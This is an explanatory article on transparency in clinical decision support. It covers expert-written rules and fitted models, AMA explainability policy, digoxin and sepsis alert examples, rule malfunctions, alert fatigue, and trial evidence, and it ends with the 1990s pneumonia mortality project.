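# Transparency requirements for AI in clinical decision support: expert-made rules, interpretable models and the evidence on safety

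## What clinical decision support is, and what it means for it to be transparent

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations. Examples include a pop-up warning that two drugs interact, an estimate of the chance that a patient will deteriorate overnight, and a list of suggested tests that opens when a doctor admits someone with chest pain. The American Medical Association (AMA) traces health care AI back to the mid-twentieth century, when most tools ran on logic that people had defined. Much decision support still works that way, and experts can inspect and correct it. But models learned from patient records are often opaque, meaning that people cannot follow the calculation, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. This opacity has led to calls for transparency, which can mean several different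 things.

### From the patient record to the decision

Suppose Ruth, who is 74, had a hip replaced two days ago. At six in the morning a nurse enters her temperature (38.6 °C), pulse (112) and breathing rate (24) in the electronic record, and the laboratory adds a raised white-cell count. The software reads these values, fills in a typical figure for a blood test that nobody ordered, and calculates a 20 percent risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This is above the hospital's alert threshold of 15 percent, so when the surgeon on duty opens Ruth's chart, an alert appears with a suggestion to take blood cultures and start antibiotics. The surgeon knows that fever and a fast pulse are common after an operation, looks at the wound, and accepts, changes or dismisses the advice.

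Any of these steps can fail. The nurse can mistype the temperature, the alarm threshold can be set too low, or the alert can arrive after someone has already given the antibiotics. Being able to see the calculation helps with only one of these steps. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, therefore argue that evaluators should judge diagnostic AI as part of a path from test to decision, and tie each output to a defined user, action and outcome.

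### Logic that experts wrote and logic fitted to data

Experts write the logic of a hand-made intervention, which may be a rule ("if temperature is above 38.3 and pulse above 90, alert"), a score, an alert, a treatment prompt or an order set (a ready-made bundle of tests and drugs for one condition). In a fitted model, an algorithm derives the logic from past patients' records by adjusting numerical weights until the predictions match those patients' outcomes.

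The AMA's Council on Science and Public Health made the same distinction in a report on explainability, printed in AMA's *Reference Committee E* (2025). It describes most AI before the 2000s as a series of if-then statements that a user could have retraced by hand, though slowly, and machine learning as a network of equations that even its designers can fail to understand. But some fitted models are short enough to read, and a hand-made system with thousands of interacting rules may not be. Many tools also combine the two. In Ruth's case, a fitted model could have produced the 20 percent while a hospital committee chose the 15 percent and wrote the text about antibiotics.

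Large language models are programs that are fitted to huge bodies of text and answer in prose, so assistants built on them count as fitted models rather than expert-made rules. The tasks that suit these assistants are now physicians' most common uses of AI. AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question, 39 percent used AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care, up from 13 percent in 2024, and 17 percent used it to assist diagnosis. AMA (2026) announced that 81 percent of physicians use AI, but this includes 9 percent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, and 72 percent reported using at least one.

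These assistants are an awkward case for transparency because their models are too large for anyone to read, yet their answers come with what looks like reasoning and often with references. Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent answers may contain unsupported claims and may change with the wording of the question. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, add that when clinicians rate a model's stated reasoning highly, this is no evidence that the reasoning matches the model's internal computation. They discuss a study in which language models reading thyroid ultrasound findings were frequently inconsistent between findings described in words and findings encoded as numbers.

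Some software now goes beyond decision support. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution asking the AMA to oppose AI as a substitute for a physician, cites a Utah pilot in which the company Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions without a clinician weighing its output first.

### Four terms for judging a model and its users

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who did not; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If a sepsis model has an AUC of 0.80, then in four out of five such pairs it gives the higher risk to the patient who went on to develop sepsis. AUC does not measure whether 20 in 100 patients given a 20 percent risk develop sepsis, or determine what risk level should trigger an alarm.

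Many risk models add up the contributions of their inputs in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event. Ruth's 20 percent risk is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or log-odds of about −1.39. If a new laboratory result adds 0.69, her log-odds rise to about −0.69, her odds double to 0.5, and her risk rises to 33 percent.

External validation means testing a model on patients from places or periods not used to build it. Epic, a vendor of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in the mid-2010s and kept its formula secret. According to the AMA council, when outside researchers tested the model, it missed 67 percent of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18 percent of hospitalized patients, although only about 7 percent had sepsis. By those figures, only about one in eight patients flagged had sepsis.

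Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. Ruth's surgeon would show it if she started antibiotics against her own sound judgment because the alert was red. People can also rely too little on automated systems. In one experiment the council cites, 81 percent of participants ignored an automated tool even after hearing that it was outperforming them. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

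### Four things that people call transparency

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues note in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) that explainability, interpretability and transparency have no agreed definitions. People use these terms for at least four different properties, and a tool can have any one of them without the others.

Disclosure is information about a tool as a whole, such as its purpose, training data, tests and limits. A model card summarizes these items in a standard format. US health IT rules called the items source attributes. Suppose the vendor of Ruth's alert publishes a card showing that the model was trained on 300,000 admissions to medical wards and that nobody has tested it on surgical patients. This may be the most useful thing her surgeon could learn. But the model is still a large neural network, and the screen still shows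 20 percent without an explanation.

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how it reaches each prediction. Suppose instead that Ruth's alert comes from a score that gives one point each for fever, fast pulse, fast breathing and a raised white-cell count, and the alert fires at four points. Anyone can check the sum, but the hospital no longer knows who chose the points, and no one knows whether the score was ever tested.

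An added explanation, or post hoc explanation, is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after the prediction. Ruth's surgeon might see a bar chart in which pulse raised the risk most and temperature came next, even if the vendor publishes neither the model nor any test of it. The chart could also be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and nobody can judge it from the chart alone.

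The evidence behind a recommendation is the research that supports the suggested action. Here the alert links to a guideline on early antibiotics for sepsis and shows how strong the underlying studies are. The surgeon can use this to confirm that sepsis needs fast treatment, but it doesn't show whether Ruth has sepsis or why the software put her risk at 20 percent.

Policy documents blur these categories. The AMA council illustrates a "white box" with a hypothetical antibiotic adviser. The black-box version prints only "treat" or "do not treat". The white-box version compares the patient with 5,000 similar patients, puts the chance of a mild viral infection at 80 percent and of a severe bacterial one at 5 percent, and advises against antibiotics because of side effects and resistance. An entirely opaque model could print the same explanation, although a physician can do more with it than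 with the bare recommendation, for instance notice that it leaves out the result of a culture.

### Correctability

A model is correctable if an expert can find a faulty part and change it with a predictable effect. For example, if staff find that the pulse item in Ruth's four-point score is triggered by nearly everyone after surgery, they can raise its cut-off for the first days after an operation and rerun the score on last year's records to see which alerts disappear.

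Being able to read a model is not enough to correct it. Its parts can depend on one another. Pulse and temperature tend to rise together, so a fitted model may divide their joint effect between them somewhat arbitrarily, and reducing the weight on pulse also changes the predictions for feverish patients. The expert also has to recognize the fault, which takes medical knowledge and often knowledge of how the data were produced. A vendor's contract may forbid edits, and someone has to retest the model after any edit.

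An explanation added to a model can reveal a fault without giving developers a way to edit it out directly. The council cites an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect the snow in the wolf pictures. The model has no "snow" term that a developer could delete, so the developer would have to collect better pictures and retrain it.

### Who asks for transparency, and for what

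A clinician at the bedside has to decide whether to act on one output for one patient, often within minutes. In the interviews on computer-read electrocardiograms reported in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, most clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision as long as high accuracy was guaranteed, and some pointed out that emergencies leave no time for explanations. The 14 Australian critical care experts interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* valued explanations, particularly in complex or unfamiliar cases, provided they were clear, plausible and actionable.

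Kelly and colleagues watched psychologists at a Danish online clinic try a model that predicts which treatment program suits a patient. The psychologists liked seeing the model's uncertainty and the answers that counted for and against each prediction. They would trust it for low-risk work such as screening before an interview, and they asked for continuing evaluation data. Kelly and colleagues distinguish trust based on reasoning a clinician recognizes from trust based on test results, and the psychologists wanted both.

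Designing one explanation that suits everybody looks hard. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, preferred a decision tree to a probability chart or a counterfactual example. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians rated three explanation methods for how understandable and actionable they were, and no two clinicians reached even moderate agreement on any method.

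A hospital buying a tool needs to know whether it will work on its own patients, and this depends mostly on what the developer discloses. The AMA policy that Tyroch reprints lists what developers should tell purchasers and physicians: regulatory status, intended use and population, known limits, the source, size, dates and diversity of the training data, and validation results, including performance at similar institutions. Physicians who lack this information should think carefully about whether to use the product. Clinicians seldom ask about the data unprompted. Among 16 qualitative articles in the review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, 14 found that health professionals wanted the output explained, and only three found interest in how developers had prepared the data. That is one reason to involve both purchasers and physicians in buying a tool. In the AMA's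 survey, 85 percent of physicians wanted to be consulted on adoption or responsible for it.

Developers need access to a model's inner workings and to the cases it gets wrong so they can find faults. They also have a motive to keep both from outsiders. The council points out that US law generally does not allow patents on mathematical formulas, so companies may guard an algorithm as a trade secret.

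A regulator decides whether a company may sell a product for a stated use, so it needs claims it can check. Legal duties differ between jurisdictions, but regulators need test results rather than a persuasive chart.

Patients may want to know why they are not getting a treatment, and whether a person made the decision. In the largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. Of those who answered, 72.9 percent wanted AI and physicians to diagnose together, with physicians making the final decision, and 70.2 percent preferred explainable AI to a more accurate system whose decision path they could not follow. The survey used a convenience sample, about half of it from radiology departments. I think the wording matters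 more than the sample, because the explainable option was described as having "a high degree of accuracy" and patients were not told how much accuracy they would give up.

Other studies show that people's preference between explainability and accuracy depends heavily on how the question is framed. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* compares two of them. Dermatology patients who weighed several features of a system at once gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6 versus 20.6 percent). In UK citizens' juries, where members had to choose one or the other, 86 to 92 percent preferred accuracy in health care.

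### The American Medical Association's policy

In June 2025 the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy on explainability, based on the council's report. It has no legal force, but it is unusually specific for a statement from the profession. *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) gives the text, which says that explainable AI with safety and efficacy data "should be the expected form" of clinical tools. Under the policy, exceptions should be rare and justified, and they also need safety and efficacy data. An explanation counts only if a qualified human can interpret it and act on it. An independent party such as a regulator or specialty society, rather than the developer, should judge whether a tool qualifies. Explainability must not replace other proof of safety and efficacy, such as randomized trials, and concerns about intellectual property should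 not outweigh the need for an explanation.

The council insists on trials because it doubts that explanation should be a strict requirement. Physicians have long used acetaminophen without fully knowing how it relieves pain, because testing showed it to be safe and effective. The council also describes a model that detected type 2 diabetes from recordings of 11 spoken words with over 70 percent accuracy, although current medical knowledge cannot explain the link between speech and the disease. A rule that admitted only explainable tools could exclude a cheap screening test like this one.

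The policy's test is whether a qualified person can interpret and use the explanation. It does not cover faithfulness, so an explanation can pass even if it misdescribes the model. Independent reviewers could check for this, but the adopted text does not require them to.

A year later, in June 2026, the delegates turned to the evidence behind recommendations. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) describes the resulting policy. The AMA will promote enough transparency for physicians to make sound decisions with AI decision support, and will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for attributing and evaluating evidence. The wording is cautious, since the information disclosed "may include" data sources and the grading of medical evidence, depending on the tool.

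## How experts build rules, scores and alerts by hand

Experts who build a rule, score or alert by hand start with a harm that clinicians want to prevent and turn it into a few lines of if-then logic in a hospital's computer. Writing the logic is usually the easy part. People also have to decide what counts as dangerous, which data the software will read, and whom it will interrupt and when. Someone then has to keep checking the tool for as long as it runs.

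### An alert for digoxin and low potassium

Digoxin treats heart failure and some irregular heart rhythms, but a useful dose is close to a poisonous one. Potassium competes with digoxin for the same pump on the surface of heart cells. When blood potassium falls, more digoxin binds, and a previously safe dose can cause a dangerous rhythm. Many patients on digoxin also take diuretics, which often lower potassium. Low potassium in a patient on digoxin is a good target for an alert because the harm is serious, the fix is cheap, and the laboratory result is often already on file.

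A textbook can tell doctors to correct low potassium in patients taking digoxin. Software needs to know which test to read, how old the result may be and what number counts as low. A first version of the rule might look like this, with potassium in mmol/L:

    When:  a clinician orders digoxin
    Read:  the latest blood potassium from the past 24 hours
    If there is no result:       suggest a potassium test
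    If the result is below 3.5:  show it and suggest potassium replacement

Experts have to choose each number in a rule, such as the potassium level below which a digoxin order triggers an alert. *Potassium Disorders* (Viera and Wouk, 2015) defines low potassium as a level under 3.6 and reports it in up to 21 percent of hospitalized patients. If digoxin patients resemble other inpatients, that cut-off could interrupt as many as one order in five. A cut-off of 3.0 would interrupt far fewer, but it would give no warning for a patient at 3.1.

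*The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior* (Steele, Eisert and colleagues, 2005) describes how Denver Health, a public health system in Colorado, built alerts for five kinds of drug–laboratory problem, including low potassium. A physician and a pharmacist revised the criteria in a vendor's ready-made rules, and a second physician reviewed them. The team took its cut-offs from the laboratory's normal ranges and accepted results up to six months old, which may suit a stable outpatient but would be far too long for someone in hospital on a new diuretic. Clinicians often saw no need to repeat the test, which led Steele and colleagues to suspect that the alerts fired for abnormalities too mild to matter.

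A warning sometimes works better when a new lab result triggers it than when a drug order does. In *A Trial of Automated Safety Alerts for Inpatient Digoxin Use*, Galanter, Polikaitis and DiDomenico (2004) compared clinicians' behavior in the six months before and after a hospital introduced digoxin alerts. When a patient had no known potassium level at ordering, the share of cases in which clinicians checked it within an hour rose from 9 to 57 percent. When the level was already known to be low, an alert at ordering did not increase potassium replacement. An alert triggered by a new low result increased replacement within an hour from 6 to 35 percent. So the rule above needs a second trigger for when the laboratory reports low potassium in a patient already taking digoxin.

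A hospital can test an alert by running it silently before clinicians see it. The Denver hospital did this for 17 weeks, recording when the rules would have fired and what clinicians did. Clinicians ordered the relevant laboratory test 38.5 percent of the time during the silent period and 51.1 percent of the time once the alerts appeared. Without the silent period, the hospital could have credited the alerts with the full 51.1 percent. Developers also need to compare alerts with patients' charts, because a silent run repeats any error in the data. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial of alerts for newer blood thinners in which 16 of 243 alerts were false because the data were incomplete. The team also had to fix two errors in design or execution.

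Even a well-built rule that warns of low potassium misses some cases of digoxin poisoning. Digoxin can poison a patient whose potassium is normal, for instance because failing kidneys clear too little of the drug. A large acute overdose raises potassium, because digoxin blocks the pumps that move it into cells. *Good Outcome after Digoxin Toxicity Despite Very High Serum Potassium Level* (Zand, Asadi and Katibeh, 2011) cites a review of acute poisoning without antibody treatment in which everyone with potassium above 5.5 died, as did half of those between 5.0 and 5.5. No patient below 5.0 died, so a low-potassium rule would not have fired for any of the patients who died.

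The rule also fires when there is nothing to do. A potassium drip may already be running, or a doctor may be renewing an old order for someone who has been stable at 3.4 for years. In *Validation of automated event triggers using laboratory values* (2003), only 57 percent of 66 laboratory-based digoxin alerts pointed to a preventable event. Developers can add exceptions, such as "do not fire if a clinician ordered potassium in the past four hours", but this one also blocks the warning when a drip was ordered and never started.

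### MYCIN and rule languages

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics for severe infections. It contained several hundred if-then rules written with the help of specialists, each with a number for how strongly the evidence supported its conclusion. The program worked backward from a question, such as which organism was causing the infection. It looked for rules that could answer the question, then for the facts those rules required, and prompted the doctor for any that were missing. A doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a prompt, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion.

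These explanations were almost certain to be faithful, because MYCIN displayed the same rules that it ran. The medical quality of the rules had to be judged separately. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatment plans for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had written them. They rated MYCIN's plans acceptable 65 percent of the time, and no Stanford faculty specialist scored above 62.5 percent. MYCIN still never entered routine use. A consultation could take half an hour of typing, and hospitals had few electronic records that the program could use.

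Later systems read the patient record directly. Arden Syntax, a rule language from around 1990, puts each decision in a medical logic module, a short text file that lists the triggering event, the data, the condition and the message. The file also has fields for the author, the purpose and the supporting literature. The digoxin rule would fit in one or two modules, and a clinician could follow most of it.

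Arden modules are hard to link to hospital data because Arden Syntax does not standardize the names that hospitals give their laboratory tests and drugs. Each hospital therefore writes its own database queries inside the module. Denver's rules were Arden modules. Their logic stayed intact, but staff had to rewrite portions to match the local laboratory, pharmacy and ordering databases.

### Order sets and point scores

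An order set changes what is easiest to order, without interrupting anyone. *Decreasing Hypoglycemia following Insulin Administration for Inpatient Hyperkalemia* (2020), for example, describes an order set for insulin, which treats dangerously high potassium by moving it into cells but can also push blood sugar too low. The order set made blood sugar checks mandatory after the insulin. The checks found low blood sugar after 21 percent of treatments, nearly always within three hours, and poor kidney function and high insulin doses raised the risk. After the hospital revised the set, the rate fell to 10 percent. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care may have contributed.

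In a point score, a panel decides how much each finding should count. The UK's Royal College of Physicians published the National Early Warning Score in 2012. It gives up to 3 points for each of six measurements and 2 more if the patient needs extra oxygen. Ruth, the hip patient with the sepsis alert, would get 1 point for her temperature of 38.6, 2 for her pulse of 112 and 2 for her breathing rate of 24. If everything else were normal, her total would be 5, at which the College advises an urgent review. With a pulse of 110, she would score 4, below that threshold.

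Ruth's score changed when her pulse fell by two beats, though she was not much safer. Panels accept such jumps because a nurse can add up whole numbers at the bedside. The College's working group relied on clinical judgment, but it started from an earlier score that researchers had tuned on patient records. For other scores, an algorithm chooses the points.

### Prompts that reach patients between visits

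A just-in-time adaptive intervention sends support to a person's phone when it is likely to help. The prompts go to patients, so they are at the edge of clinical decision support, but specialists write them much as they write alerts. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* illustrates the parts with a program for people trying to quit smoking. Every two hours during the day (the decision points), the program uses if-then decision rules to offer a simple coping exercise, a more demanding one or nothing, depending on the person's stress level (the tailoring variable). The short-term aim is for the person to use a coping strategy within the hour, and the long-term aim is seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12.

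The diabetes program in *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support* also works this way. Its developers coded each message by behavioral goal, time of day and the obstacle it addresses, and the software picks at random among the messages that fit a person's answers. But specialists often don't know which rule is best. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* describes good decision rules as hard to design and notes that developers increasingly use AI to tune them. The field is also small, at least in mental health, where the 2025 review *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* found only five distinct interventions.

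Reinforcement learning can tune a rule by letting an algorithm try actions, measure the results and shift toward what works. HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk, did not use it at first. In the first study, which *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) analyzes, the app sent suggestions at random with a fixed probability at five set times a day, but never to a person who was driving or already walking. The next version, described in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send a suggestion at each of five times the participant had picked. The algorithm could not experiment freely because, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) explains, too many prompts burden people, who get used to them and disengage.

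In Oralytics, a program to improve toothbrushing among people at risk of dental disease, the algorithm decides twice a day whether to send a prompt an hour before the person usually brushes. People decided nearly everything else about the program. The prompts use ideas from health psychology such as reciprocity, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024). For instance, a participant may win a small gift or one for a favorite charity.

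The designers also set the algorithm's goal to discourage excessive prompting. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, define the reward as brushing quality minus a penalty that can apply only when a prompt is sent. Sending a prompt is penalized if the person has been brushing well and has already received many prompts, and a further penalty applies if recent prompts exceed a second limit. Without these penalties, an algorithm optimized only for the next brushing session could keep prompting people until they stopped reading the messages.

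For a person in a given situation, the algorithm estimates the advantage x of sending over not sending. An S-shaped curve turns x into a probability of sending:

p(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / [1 + c·exp(−b·x)]^k

Here b, c and k are positive constants that set the curve's shape. The value of p approaches L_max when x is very large and L_min when x is strongly negative. The algorithm averages p over the uncertainty in x. Because the team set L_min above 0 and L_max below 1, the algorithm sometimes withholds a prompt that is predicted to help and sometimes sends one that is predicted to be useless. Participants lose a little benefit, but researchers can still compare what happens with and without a prompt. Staff also checked every day whether anyone was getting too many or too few prompts.

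*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on 79 participants with 140 decisions each. The algorithm's server went down twice, affecting 23 people and then 24, and their phones kept using the last schedule they had received. The algorithm learned that prompts helped in the evening when a person had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. It also learned to hold back morning prompts from people who were already brushing well and using the app. Simulations showed that chance could easily have produced a third pattern that looked like learning.

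All participants shared one model because 140 decisions provide little data for learning an individual's habits. In simulations, sharing raised average brushing quality only slightly, from 69.4 seconds with separate models to 69.7. These analyses concern what the algorithm learned and don't show whether Oralytics improves anyone's teeth.

### Why experts still write rules

Experts can base a rule on treatments that trials have tested. Hospital records are a riskier guide, because a dangerous condition can look mild in them if staff always treated it aggressively. US regulation can also favor software if clinicians can review the guidelines it is based on. But evidence that a treatment works does not show that an alert about it will help. Anticoagulants prevent strokes in many people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Yet *Clinical decision support systems to optimize adherence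 to anticoagulant guidelines* pooled nine randomized trials with 25,573 patients and found no significant increase in prescribing. It also found large drops in heart attacks and in strokes and other clots, but these are hard to attribute to the software because prescribing barely changed.

The link to evidence can also be missing. Aksu, Gashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Effectiveness of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* that publications on decision support often do not make clear the scientific basis for its advice. Even when trials support an action, they rarely establish the cut-off for taking it. Denver's cut-off, for example, came from the laboratory's reference ranges.

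Scarce data are a stronger reason to start with expert judgment. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes how the Oralytics team began its design with brushing records from just 32 people over 28 days. Nobody in that earlier study had received a prompt, so the records held no information about how people respond to one, and experts had to supply the first guesses. Such guesses then need as much testing as a fitted model would.

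Staff can also read a rule and change it. St. Jude's *Customized drug interaction alerts address alert fatigue, protect patients* describes how the children's research hospital used a survey, a panel of clinicians and override data to find its worst drug interaction alerts. The team made 26 changes, some removing alerts and others adding context. These changes affected 47 percent of alerts, and overrides fell by 40 percent. The hospital could see what it was changing and measure the effect on overrides, though a drop in overrides doesn't prove that patients became safer.

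### Rules that break without anyone noticing

Being able to read a rule helps only if someone checks it. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert suggested a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that can disturb the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Existing patients kept the old code, so the number of alerts fell gradually. A researcher discovered the fault in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. By then the system had failed to issue an estimated 9,774 alerts.

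Another rule reminded clinicians to test two-year-olds for lead. Someone, apparently by accident, added conditions on sex and smoking status but left their values blank, which stopped the rule from triggering alerts. Over 850 days, about 176,700 alerts failed to appear. The number of children involved was far smaller, because one visit can trigger the same alert several times.

This case also weakens the argument that someone can answer for a hand-made rule, because a hospital may know who wrote a rule but not who last changed it. Brigham staff were supposed to log every edit and the reason for it, but the log had no entry for this one. A separate automatic log was faulty, so investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had changed, and they never learned why.

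Clinicians notice extra alerts much faster than missing ones. After a software upgrade, Brigham's system recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy, and many users complained immediately. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had seen at least one malfunction. The sample was small, and because it came from a mailing list, people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply.

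When a rule fails, the fault is often in the lists and codes it depends on rather than in the rule itself. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) describe nine failures that arose from how systems record the way a patient takes a drug. Some involved missed alerts and others needless ones. For example, a list meant for drugs that reach the bloodstream may include eye drops.

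A rule can also go wrong because the hospital around it changes. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025), a Mayo Clinic team describes an alert about infection precautions whose overrides jumped in April 2023. Its code had not changed, but Mayo had just ended universal masking for COVID-19. The panel of more than thirty experts who oversee decision support at Mayo was unfamiliar with the alert, which is not very surprising given that Mayo has about 1,500 alerts that interrupt people.

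### Overrides and alert fatigue

Clinicians dismiss most of the alerts that interrupt them. At Mayo, 11 alerts produced nearly half of all overrides in the first six months of 2023. Their override rate averaged about 95 percent, compared with 75 percent for the rest. Nurses overrode an alert about suicidal thoughts 138,720 times, or 98 percent of the time. The panel traced this to a design fault. A diagnosis such as depression anywhere on the patient's problem list triggered the alert, even if the patient had come in for something else, and the alert included nothing nurses could click to act on it.

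Drug alerts perform no better. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that clinicians overrode 92 percent of 7,098 alerts. The risk is alert fatigue, in which people who repeatedly dismiss useless warnings also dismiss important ones.

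Clinicians can have good reasons to override an alert. When physicians overrode the drug interaction alerts, they said in a third of cases that they would monitor the patient, in another 27 percent that they would adjust the dose, and in about a quarter that the patient had already tolerated the combination. Some may have picked a reason just to get past the screen quickly. But a doctor who prescribes the drug and orders the right blood test has followed good advice from the alert, even though the records count it as overridden. In Denver, clinicians ordered more laboratory tests but still went ahead with 91.7 percent of the drug orders that triggered an alert.

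High override rates aren't inevitable either. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37 percent of these alerts overall, and only 14 percent on inpatient wards. The alerts were narrow and gave clinicians information they were unlikely to have. In *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, physicians in Saudi Arabia overrode 22 to 29 percent of medication alerts, depending on the setting, compared with the 49 to 96 percent reported elsewhere.

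### The average effect on care

The best overall estimate of decision support's effect comes from *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 122 controlled trials with 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group 39.4 percent received it, so decision support would raise the figure to about 45 percent. The trials compared decision support with usual care, so they don't show whether hand-made logic does better or worse than a fitted model.

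In the 30 trials that counted health outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure or hospital readmission, the median improvement was even smaller, at 0.3 percentage points. This is partly to be expected, since extra tests and prescriptions help only some of the people who get them. For vaccination, a gain of a few points across a whole population can still be worthwhile. In a linked editorial, Sarkar called current performance "disappointing" and urged a change of direction.

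Results varied widely around the average. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 points, and Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. Gains were larger in pediatrics and where few patients had been getting the recommended care. They were also 4.8 points larger for systems that made clinicians give a reason for declining advice, and 4.4 points larger for systems that let clinicians carry out the advice from the same screen. These comparisons are between different trials, so the features may not have caused the differences. Only 17 of the 122 trials took alert fatigue into account in the design, and doing so showed no clear benefit.

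Newer results are much the same. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease*, a 2025 review, covers nine trials of decision support that randomly assigned whole groups, such as clinics. Decision support improved the main outcome in three trials and had no significant effect in four. In another, it improved treatment for heart failure but not for atrial fibrillation or high cholesterol.

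Low use may explain part of this. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) found in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* that clinicians used the systems only 34.2 percent of the times they could have. Just 12.4 percent of otherwise eligible studies reported use, so the true figure is uncertain. Use was higher where developers had checked that the patient data behind the advice were available and of good quality, and where they had dealt with other obstacles to the intended change.

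## Why an accurate model can still give dangerous advice

Expert-made rules improve care only modestly, so hospitals have a reason to try models fitted to patient records, which can use far more findings than a committee can. But a fitted model can predict outcomes well and still recommend something that would kill patients. The best-known example is a 1990s pneumonia project whose members decided against using their most accurate models because nobody could interpret them.

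### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, researchers from the University of Pittsburgh, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Hospital care cost about 20 times as much, and people with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable at home. A doctor unsure whether to admit someone could consult a model that predicted the patient's risk of death.

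Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways to build a model that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. They used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia at 78 US hospitals, about 11 percent of whom had died in hospital. Each record included 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers fitted each model to 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352, counting how many of the patients predicted to survive had died. Among the roughly 30 percent of patients with the lowest predicted risk, fewer than 1.5 percent had died, whichever model was used.

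One method was a rule learner, a program that searches records for if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that a patient under 23 with blood oxygen above 47.5 is at low risk. When rules gave conflicting results for a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side. The team also set a larger penalty for labeling a patient who died as low-risk than for the opposite mistake. With a penalty 30 times as large, the program labeled 1,521 of the test patients (35 percent) low-risk, and 15 of them had died.

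The rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the chance of dying from pneumonia. This rule appears in later accounts by Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks as a graduate student, but in neither of these papers. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), the project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

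The project did not test the doctors' explanation. The database contained only patients admitted to hospital, so the pattern could also have arisen if hospitals admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia than other patients. Under either explanation, it would be dangerous to conclude that asthmatics can stay at home.

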